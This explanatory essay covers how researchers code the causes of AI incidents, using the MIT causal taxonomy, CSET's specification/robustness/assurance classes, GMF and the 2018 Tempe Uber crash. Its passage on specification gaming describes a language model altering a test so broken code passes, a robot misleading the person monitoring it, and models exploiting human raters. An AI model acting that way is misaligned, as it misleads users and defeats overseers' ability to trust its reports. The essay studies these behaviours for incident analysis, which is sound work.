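# Coding how AI incidents arise: taxonomies of failure mechanisms and lifecycle stages

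## What does it mean to code how an AI incident arose?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system played, or allegedly played, a part in harming or nearly harming people. For example, a car may brake for no reason on a highway, or a fraud-detection system may accuse innocent families. Coding an incident means assigning it to predefined categories, using a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for when to apply it. Researchers can then count incidents and compare them.

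Many codebooks sort incidents by the harm done, while others sort them by how the harm came about. The second kind records what went wrong in the system or among the people who built and used it, and when the fault was introduced. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) treats this as the main division among incident taxonomies.

### From event to code

Coders work from a database record and rarely observe the event itself. The record is based on news reports or public statements, which depend on what somebody saw or chose to disclose.

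On 9 November 2026, the first day of service, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the buses in a notice that the AI Incident Database now holds under Incident 1825. A coder can learn from the notice the time, the place, the manoeuvre and how many people were on board, but the city listed the cause as "unknown" and said it was investigating. The notice is consistent with the bus misjudging the width of the road, its map lacking the wall, or its planning software allowing too small a margin.

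The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of incident reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it and group reports about the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1828. An incident often has several reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives totals for March 2026 of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Outside groups do most of the coding, after the incidents have been recorded. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* includes schemes for harms, technical causes and broad types of risk, and leaves responsibility for each scheme with the group that contributed it. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the schemes to the whole database, though the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident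 Tracker* now classifies 1,600 of the database's incidents with a language model.

Curators compile the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository by hand from public sources. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it also covers controversies and algorithms simpler than AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from it. AIAAIC and AIID often record the same events, so adding their totals would count some incidents twice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the duplicates in September 2026 and counted 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 across both repositories.

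The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, is much larger and largely automatic. It had about 19,533 entries in early December 2026. The OECD takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news-monitoring service and uses language models to classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. Entries for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit, though nothing has yet failed in either case. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor for incidents in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm and removed those already in the other two databases, which left 6,129.

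None of the three was built mainly to record causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares them, found only optional cause fields in AIID and no explicit ones in the other two. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adds articles to an entry for four days after the event, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Investigations take months or years, so a news story that explains a crash may never be added to the original entry.

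### Harm, failure mechanism and stage

Coders can assign the wrong cause code, even with good evidence, if they confuse the harm, the failure mechanism and the stage of introduction. The harm is what people suffered. The failure mechanism is how the system, its makers or its users produced the bad outcome. The stage of introduction is when in the system's life the fault entered, which may be years before anyone noticed it.

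In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm is well documented. Families faced severe financial burdens, and many children went into foster care. But "discriminatory algorithm" describes the mechanism only vaguely, since an algorithm can discriminate because of the records it learned from, the variables its designers chose or the way officials acted on its scores. The lifecycle stage is even harder to identify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses this case as an example of an unclear timeline, because nobody can say precisely when the faulty components entered the decision process.

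The harm in an incident is also a poor guide to its mechanism. When a face-recognition system confuses two people, the same technical failure can lock someone out of a phone or put someone in jail. A wrongful arrest can happen because the software matched the wrong face or because an officer treated a weak match as proof. Coding both cases as "misidentification" records the outcome but not the mechanism.

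### One cause or several

Under single-label coding, each incident gets one code of a given kind. The results are easy to read because the shares add up to 100 per cent, and one can say, for example, that a fifth of incidents came from bad data. But when several codes fit, the coder must choose one, so the codebook needs a rule for choosing. One common-sense rule is to pick the proximate cause, the failure closest to the harm in the causal chain. Another is to pick the earliest failure. Suppose a model learned from unrepresentative records, passed a careless test and then misled a nurse who had no time to check it. Coders who follow the proximate rule will code the nurse's reliance on the model, while those who look for the earliest failure will code the data. Their totals cannot be compared, even though both groups have read the facts correctly.

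In multi-label coding, coders can give one incident several codes of the same kind. This suits accidents better, because many have contributing factors. These are conditions that made the failure or the harm more likely but weren't enough to cause it, such as the careless test in the example. But the percentages no longer sum to 100, and coders tend to give well-reported incidents more codes than obscure ones because more is known about them. Coders must also decide how far back to trace causes, since almost any failure becomes a management failure if traced back far enough. It is also harder to get two coders to agree when there are more codes to choose from.

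### Why outsiders have to infer

The company usually holds the best evidence about a cause, such as logs, training data, source code, test results and internal messages. Some organisations use this evidence to write a post-mortem, an analysis of their own failure, but few AI incidents reach the public that way. Turri and Dzombak (2022) pointed out that AI incident databases, unlike those in aviation, are not government-run and that nobody has to disclose incidents to them. Laws have since begun to require some reports, but not public ones. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act go to authorities who have no mandate to share them with the public. Companies also rarely disclose incidents in their securities filings, where Allmendinger and colleagues found reports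 of fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents they checked.

So coders infer a likely cause from the behaviour that a journalist described and what they know about the technology. If a face-recognition system fails mostly on dark-skinned people, unbalanced training data is a good guess, but poor camera exposure or a badly set matching threshold could produce similar errors. Paeth and colleagues, who edit AIID, describe crashes of the same vehicle model whose reports lack the technical details needed to tell one accident from another. They regard such uncertainty as unavoidable. Coders can partly address it with a confidence modifier, a mark beside the code that shows whether the cause is known from evidence or only judged likely.

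### What cause codes are for

The reason to code causes anyway is that a large set of incident stories is hard to learn from. Paeth and colleagues argue that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing recurrences as the descriptive data attached to it.

The most direct use of coding how incidents arose is to find repeated failures. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a category of "incident variants", which share causative factors, involve the same systems and produce similar harms. Recognising a variant therefore requires some view of the cause. A search by harm alone would also miss cases where the same fault caused a different harm.

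Codes also affect which remedy is chosen. If the wall was missing from the Toyooka bus's map, the operator needs to survey the route again, but if the planning software left too small a margin, a better map will not help. Here a wrong code is worse than a missing one, because it leads people to spend money and attention on the wrong repair.

The third use, comparing systems or industries, requires better data than the other uses. Whether chatbots appear to fail through misuse more often than medical software, for example, depends on which failures get into the news, and raw counts also rise with the number of people using a system.

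### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, and one employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

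The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the collision with evidence that coders of AI incidents usually lack: a playback of the sensor data, video of the road and the operator, and records from the operator's phone. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision in detail.

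| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately travelling along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
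| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in time, from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for jaywalking. The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

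Uber built in the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When an emergency called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system held off while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator that this second had begun. Afterwards, it would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, as it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

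The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its system was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

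The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She told investigators she had been paying attention to the system's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

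Uber's test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings beforehand. Yet the company knew that phones were a problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

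The NTSB, which does not assign blame, said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom fails) as contributing factors. The others were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight of testing. The report's findings include the unstable classifications and Volvo's disabled automatic braking, but the statement of probable cause mentions neither. Someone who coded the crash from that statement alone would have little reason to suspect that the software had mistaken the pedestrian for a vehicle and a bicycle.

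## What do entity, intent and timing reveal about a cause?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the "causal taxonomy" in *The AI Risk Repository* to sort published descriptions of what might go wrong with AI. Sidhu and colleagues consider it perhaps the most prominent scheme for coding causes. It has only three variables. Entity is who or what caused the problem, intent is whether the problem was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and timing is whether it occurred before or after deployment. The MIT AI Incident Tracker later applied the taxonomy to actual incidents.

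### The definitions

| Variable | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk arises from humans and AI interacting, or its source is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
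| | Other | The description does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before the AI's deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after the AI's training and deployment |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both phases, or the description gives no clear time |

Each risk gets one value per variable, which makes 27 possible combinations. If two values fit, the coder chooses "other". Slattery and colleagues count choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using it improperly as human causes, for example, and a system generating harmful content as an AI cause. They class a vulnerability caused by a coding error as a pre-deployment risk. They take deployment to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

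Coders record a risk as the document presents it and do not infer an intent or deeper cause that it does not state. This rule suits a review of published lists, because their wording is the evidence. Journalists write most of the descriptions of incidents, so an incident's code depends on which cause the news coverage emphasised.

### From eight pathways to three variables

The scheme descends from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a short paper that appeared at a workshop in 2016. It combines two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes to give eight pathways by which an AI system might become dangerous. People might make a system dangerous on purpose, for instance by sabotaging its code, or by mistake, through bugs or badly chosen goals. The environment might make it dangerous, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Or the system might become dangerous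 independently, by modifying itself.

The stage in this grid is when a system acquires its undesirable properties, which is close to what an incident coder would call the stage of introduction. But Yampolskiy did not apply the idea strictly, since the pathway for mistakes after deployment includes undetected bugs and design errors that were already in the system. Yampolskiy also conceded that problems can enter at both stages and that most would fit several pathways.

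Slattery and colleagues turned the grid into a codebook using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers code a sample of their material with an existing framework, change the categories where the material does not fit, and repeat. Their material was a collection of risks from earlier taxonomies, which has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They chose Yampolskiy's framework because it was simple, comprehensive, widely cited and clear enough in its definitions. To make it usable, they first split "cause" into two variables, one for whether the danger came from inside or outside the system and one for whether anyone intended it.

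Three authors then coded a set of risks and found the scope of "cause" unclear because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". They had used "environment" only when there was no actor, so they moved it out of the intent variable. In the second round, two coders reduced every variable to two main values and an "other". In the third, four experts and prospective users reviewed the result. One objected that an AI tool is no more an actor than a gun is, and "actor" became "entity".

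These changes made the scheme easier to apply but moved it further from describing failure mechanisms. A car that misreads a pedestrian and a chatbot that invents a drug dose can both be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The taxonomy has no place to record how each system failed, which an engineer would need to know to prevent a recurrence.

### Feared risks and reported incidents

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. Most of the other entries contained too little information or did not describe a risk. The AI Incident Database displays the codes that the tracker's language model assigned to 988 incidents.

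| Variable | Value | Share of 1,480 catalogued risks | Share of 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | 30% | 1% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

The catalogue's percentages measure how often authors wrote about a kind of risk, which may have little to do with how often it happens. The most common combination of entity, intent and timing was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, at 18 per cent, followed by an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment, at 14 per cent.

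The boundary between human and AI causes is unclear. When a system learns a bias from incomplete data, a person chose the data but the system developed the bias. Slattery and colleagues list the choice of poor training data as a human cause, yet they coded 64 per cent of the risks of unfair discrimination as unintentional and caused by AI, and 8 per cent as unintentional and caused by humans. A search for data mistakes among the human-caused risks would probably miss many of them. One person coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

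The share of incidents coded as intentional depends on the date of the count. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* puts the share at 51 per cent, with 2 per cent of incidents coded as pre-deployment. The Initiative now describes the intentional share as about half. The 42 per cent in the smaller set is probably lower because that set has fewer recent incidents. According to the Initiative's timeline, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with a human cause, while fraud and scams made up a growing share of the database.

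The near disappearance of "other" is harder to explain. Incidents are more concrete than lines in a risk list, so fewer should be unclear, but news reports often leave the cause open. A coder who uses "other" for only 1 incident in 100 is probably choosing the most likely answer in many cases where nobody knows the cause.

The counts also suggest that entity and intent do not always describe the same actor. The language model coded 416 incidents as intentional but gave only 289 an entity other than AI, so it must have coded at least 127 as both intentional and caused by AI. In most of these, the intention presumably belonged to a person who used or designed the system, since the same model put at most 8 of the 988 incidents in the category for AI systems pursuing their own goals.

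### How much information does each variable carry?

One can measure how well a variable separates incidents by its entropy, the average amount of information gained by learning its value. If the values have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. For intent, with 51 per cent intentional and 49 per cent not, the average information is 0.51 × 0.971 + 0.49 × 1.029, or almost exactly 1 bit. For timing, with 2 per cent pre-deployment and 98 per cent not, it is 0.02 × 5.644 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14 bits. Intent therefore carries about seven times as much information as timing.

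Counting "other" as a separate value changes little. Across the 988 incidents, entity carries 0.93 bits of information, intent 1.07 and timing 0.22, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three values. Timing carried 1.31 bits for the catalogued risks, so it lost most of its information when the tracker applied it to incidents.

Timing reveals little about an incident's cause because it barely varies. The tracker codes 98 per cent of incidents as "post-deployment". Knowing the timing can therefore reduce uncertainty about another variable, such as the failure mechanism, by at most 0.14 bits on average, because a variable cannot give more information about something else than it carries itself.

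Small coding errors also do more damage when one value is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly pre-deployment and that a coder gets the timing wrong 2 per cent of the time. The coder will wrongly mark about 20 of the other 980 incidents as pre-deployment, so about half of the pre-deployment codes will be mistakes. The rare value may still help pick out unusual cases, and a person could read all 22 pre-deployment incidents in the smaller set in a day or two. But a rise in the pre-deployment share from 2 to 3 per cent would not be meaningful until someone had read the incidents to check their coding.

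Entropy measures only how evenly the codes are spread. A coder who coded intent by tossing a coin would also produce a full bit of entropy per incident, so the figure for intent matters only if most of the codes are right.

### Why almost every incident is post-deployment

Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on unrepresentative records in 2023 and sells it to hospitals in 2024, and the model misses a tumour in 2025. Slattery and colleagues define timing as the stage at which the risk occurs, so a coder would naturally choose post-deployment, even though the fault arose in training. The same would be true of nearly any fault from training or design, because a system seldom hurts anyone until people use it. A database of harms and near-harms will therefore consist almost entirely of post-deployment events, regardless of when the faults arose.

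The definition is not entirely consistent, though. Slattery and colleagues give vulnerabilities from coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, but an attacker would usually exploit those after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the variable as the lifecycle stage "the harm stems from", which would make the missed tumour pre-deployment. If the coder had followed that reading, far more than 2 per cent of incidents would probably be pre-deployment, because so many involve systems that did not work well enough.

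So the 2 per cent is not evidence that developers introduce few faults. A regulator who read it that way might fund monitoring of finished products when better testing before release would have prevented more of the harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of real incidents as an open problem, and timing is a clear example. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that developers now retrain and update models after release, so one system may pass through "before" and "after" many times. Finer lifecycle schemes try to record the stage where the fault entered.

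### What the scheme does well

The taxonomy is quick to use because a short news story often contains enough detail to code entity, intent and timing, whereas few stories contain enough to identify a flaw in a model's training. It was also the easiest of the five taxonomies in the tracker's small 2026 pilot. Every language model matched the two experts' agreed codes more often than the experts had initially matched each other.

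The same nine values cover a voice-cloning scam, a biased benefits system and a car crash. None of them refers to a particular technology, so they should not go out of date when the technology changes. This makes comparison easier. Mylius (2025) argues in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that recoding datasets that used incompatible schemes would let researchers look for patterns across all of them.

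Entity and intent are also more useful together than either is alone. Fraud with a cloned voice is coded as human and intentional, while a robot dropping a box on someone is coded as AI and unintentional. The fraud calls for controls on who can use a tool and how, and the accident calls for a more reliable machine. The yearly rise in intentional incidents is relevant to a policymaker deciding how to divide a budget between preventing misuse and preventing malfunction, even though it partly reflects what people report.

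### The code for the Tempe crash

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is Incident 4 in the AI Incident Database. Its machine-generated classification is AI for entity, unintentional for intent and post-deployment for timing.

Intent is the easiest to defend. Uber's choices about braking were deliberate, but nobody expected a pedestrian's death to follow.

The entity is much less clear. The software's unstable classifications support "AI", while the NTSB's statement of probable cause supports "human". The failure to plan for jaywalkers, which *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) puts in its headline, also supports "human", although the humans would then be Uber's engineers, not the operator. One could also argue for "other", because a distracted person and a faulty system together caused the harm. The 25 news reports in the database do not settle it, since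 some headlines blame a software bug and others focus on the television show the operator was streaming.

Timing depends on what counts as deployment. Uber had deployed the car in the sense that it was on a public road, where it could kill someone. But it was a test vehicle with an Uber employee at the wheel, so if deployment means use by end users and not just by developers, Uber had not yet deployed it. A coder who used that definition and accepted the NTSB's finding on probable cause would enter human, unintentional and pre-deployment, and would agree with the database only on intent.

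## Was the fault in the specification, the robustness or the oversight?

Coding an incident by entity, intent and timing does not record how the system failed. A framework from AI safety research fills part of that gap. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published "Building safe artificial intelligence", which sorted the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. It was the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, and Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* that later posts would broadly fit the same framework.

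In a specification failure, the system pursues the wrong objective. In a robustness failure, the objective is sound but the system malfunctions because its surroundings or inputs change or somebody attacks it. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or correct the system.

The DeepMind researchers were dividing up a field of research, where they could know the intended behaviour in advance. That knowledge makes problems easier to classify, as an earlier DeepMind paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), shows. The researchers built small simulated worlds in which a program learned from a reward it could observe, and they scored it with a performance function hidden from it. A problem was one of specification if the reward and the performance function differed, and one of robustness if they matched but the program could still behave badly. After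 a real accident nobody has such a function, so a coder must guess what the designers would have put in it.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) separates three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer builds in, usually a simplified proxy. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018) credits the terms "ideal" and "revealed" to DeepMind's blog and adds that discrepancies between the two also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software.

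Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that should move a mug to another place within a certain time without breaking anything. The designer might reward it for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. A robot that delivers a cracked mug on time would score well, because the reward doesn't depend on the mug's condition. This is a specification failure, a gap between what the designer wants and what the design rewards.

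Suppose the designer adds a penalty for breakage, and the robot learns to carry china mugs safely but crushes the first paper cup it picks up. The objective now covers the damage, so the gap is between the design and the robot's actual behaviour, and this is a robustness failure. The designer would fix the original robot, which had no breakage penalty, by changing its objective, and this one by training it on more kinds of cup. Assurance depends on whether the owner can notice that either robot is misbehaving and stop it, and doesn't correspond to a separate gap.

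Amazon's experimental tool for screening job applicants is a real-world example of a specification failure. Rudner and Toner explain that the company wanted to find strong candidates but trained the model on the résumés of people it had already hired. The model learned to prefer similar applicants and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers discovered this after several months, and it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool. The model did what its objective rewarded, so the failure did not depend on unusual inputs.

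*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) illustrates a robustness failure with a 2018 incident in China. A camera system meant to catch jaywalkers detected a woman's face in an advertisement on a passing bus and treated her as a pedestrian. The system's aim of identifying people in the road was clear enough, but it failed to distinguish a picture of a person from a real one.

Assurance failures are harder to isolate, because something else usually has to go wrong before monitoring matters. The Tempe crash is the best-documented example. The software did not warn the operator when it delayed braking, and by then she was monitoring poorly. The NTSB counted 23 glances towards the bottom of the centre console in about the last three minutes before the crash.

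### The division as a field for coders

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, turned the three classes into a code for classifying incidents. Its taxonomy became the first complete one in the AI Incident Database in July 2021. A changing group of Georgetown students filled it in, according to *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021). The database's *CSETv0* page preserves the definitions and results for the field "Causative factors within AI system".

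| Code | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or similar party | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment, its inputs or changes in them | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | No definition given | 22 |

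The table contains 118 codes, but the taxonomy's yes-or-no fields total only 100 incidents, so some incidents received more than one code. If the students never combined "unclear" with another code, the 78 incidents not coded "unclear" have 96 codes between them, and at least nine must have more than one.

Specification probably came first because its definition is so wide. Arnold and Toner, who both worked on the taxonomy, describe a specification failure as a system "trying to achieve something subtly different" from what people intended, but the taxonomy's field requires only that the system's behaviour did not match their intentions. That is true of almost every accident, so a coder who followed the wording literally could apply the code to nearly all of them, including the camera that misread the bus. In Rudner and Toner's terms, the field covers the whole gap between the ideal and the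 revealed specification, which includes robustness failures. The 45 incidents are therefore weak evidence that wrong objectives did more damage than brittleness.

CSET's definition of assurance is narrower than the research idea. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, included in assurance understanding and monitoring a system both before and during operation. Under CSET's wording, a company's release of a system with no way to check it would get the assurance code only if control also failed in use.

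The "unclear" count is surprisingly low. The students were unsure about the causative factors in 22 incidents but unsure whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred in 44, even though news reports usually contain more about harm than about the inside of a system. Some of the 44 may reflect doubt about what counts as harm, but the students must also have inferred many causes from the systems' behaviour alone. The field had no way to record confidence, so a cause established by investigators is recorded the same way as a guess.

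The sample is also unrepresentative of AI failures in general. McGregor warned that much of the early data came from people at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, which then ran the database, and that this helped make Google, Facebook and Amazon some of the most frequently reported companies. Google had developed 18 of the systems in the CSET set. The AI Incident Database no longer includes the first version of CSET's taxonomy in its list of applied taxonomies. It does include the second version, which concentrates on harms.

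### When several codes fit

Failing to stop a malfunctioning machine does not cause the malfunction. An assurance failure is often a missing defence, like an unfastened seat belt, which helps explain an injury but not the collision. Coders can count missing defences in two ways, which give very different totals. If they count every absent safeguard, almost any incident that hurt somebody is an assurance failure, because no one prevented the harm. If they count a missing defence only when reporters mention it, the total reflects how interested reporters are in supervision.

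In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, which introduced the more technical GMF scheme, Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a biased system that nobody can diagnose or repair because it lacks transparency. The bias causes the bad outputs, and the lack of transparency allows them to continue. CSETv0 put both kinds of failure in the same field, but a codebook could record them separately, with one field for what went wrong and another for which defence was missing.

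Even specialists who share the framework put the same problem in different classes. Leike and colleagues treated safe interruptibility, meaning that a system does not resist being switched off, as a specification problem, while ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop placed it under assurance. The workshop also put unfairness from unrepresentative samples under specification, but Arnold and Toner count a similar problem as a robustness failure. Their invented skin-cancer app performs badly on dark skin because its makers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. Either class is defensible, because one can think of the data as part of the app's instructions, in which case its makers set it the wrong task, or think of dark skin as an unfamiliar input, in which case they set it the right task but it was not robust.

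Identifying a misspecification also requires knowing what the designers intended, which companies seldom publish. Social media platforms have used models that maximise engagement, such as time spent on the site, and these learned to recommend disinformation and extremist material to some users. Rudner and Toner call this a misspecification, assuming that the ideal was "presumably" to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. But they also accept that a well-specified system can do harm if its designer is indifferent to it. If executives knew about the extremist material and accepted it for the sake of growth, the model's objective matched what they wanted and was not misspecified. The same harm to users would therefore be coded differently depending on internal messages that a journalist may never see.

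### Systems that game their objectives

Specification gaming seems the clearest part of the specification class. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing game that earned points by looping endlessly in a harbour and repeatedly catching fire instead of finishing the race. They also describe a noughts-and-crosses program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. In both experiments, researchers could read the objective in the code and compare it with the behaviour.

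Rudner and Toner expected engineers to catch the simplest cases well before deployment, which would keep them out of incident databases. That assumption is less safe with language models. Developers train them with automatic graders such as software tests, and the models sometimes learn to pass the tests without doing the task. Suppose a user asks such a model to repair a program, and it alters the test so that the broken program passes. The loophole was in the reward the developer used months earlier, not in the user's request, which was clear. The user, who saw the model repair other programs correctly, may mistake this for a robustness failure. A codebook therefore has to state whose specification counts. The CSET definition mentions both designers and operators but gives no rule for cases where only one of them specified the task badly.

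The boundary between specification and assurance is even weaker. Arnold and Toner mention a robot that learned to make the person monitoring it think it was succeeding. If a person's approval is the reward, misleading that person both exploits the specification and defeats the oversight. Rudner and Toner list learning from human feedback among the ways to avoid bad objectives, but a system trained this way can learn to exploit the judgement of the people who rate it. The same applies when a second model does the grading.

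Specification gaming would work better as its own code than as a subtype of specification. Investigators with logs can check whether a system met the measured target and whether it did the task, without deciding who specified what. A coder who has only a news story can rarely tell gaming from an ordinary mistake, since both leave the task undone.

### How the Tempe code changed with the evidence

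How a coder classified the Tempe crash would have depended on when they coded it. The day after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported the police chief's opinion that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or the software was driving, and on that evidence the only sensible code was "unclear".

Later that year, CNET's *Uber's fatal self-driving crash reportedly caused by software* (2018) cited two unnamed people who said that the software had detected the woman but had not reacted at once because Uber had tuned it to ignore harmless objects such as plastic bags. That suggests a robustness failure, or a specification failure if Uber had put too much weight on avoiding false alarms. Beene and Levin reported in November 2019 that the software had no provision for jaywalkers, which points more directly to a specification failure.

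The full investigation supports all three codes. It supports robustness because the system's classifications of a woman pushing a bicycle were unstable. But the conditions were fairly ordinary. The road was dry and lit, Uber allowed testing at night, and the system logged no sensor or system failures during the trip. The unusual input was a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

The rules that Uber's engineers wrote for tracking and braking are evidence of a specification fault. For example, Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although police calculated that the car could have slowed at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Rudner and Toner define specification in terms of the objectives of learning systems, whereas Uber's engineers wrote these rules by hand, but the gap between what Uber wanted and what it built is of the same kind.

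The assurance code clearly applies, but people disagree about whose failure it was. On his site Visual Expert, human factors specialist Marc Green disputes the NTSB's finding that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. He argues that a person watching an automated car will inevitably lose vigilance, which would put the fault in Uber's plan to rely on her.

If only one code were allowed, specification would be the best choice. An attentive operator might have saved the woman, but the same rules would still have endangered the next person who crossed as she did. Uber's repairs after the crash fit this reading. It changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it and to apply the maximum allowed braking even when that could only reduce the force of an impact. It also made Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking available while Uber's system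 was driving, which added a defence that did not depend on the operator's attention.

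## How does the AI Incident Database code technical causes it cannot observe?

CSET's students had no way to record whether a cause was established or guessed. The 2023 Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) records this for every label and covers the technology in more detail than CSET's three classes. Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF so that experts could infer a likely cause from publicly available facts.

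### Three linked sets of labels

In GMF, a goal is the task a system performs, such as "Face Recognition". Methods and technologies describe how the makers built it, for example with a "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Failure causes are technical reasons for the misbehaviour, such as "Distributional Bias". News reports nearly always reveal the goal and often give clues to the method, but a coder usually needs expert knowledge to suggest a cause.

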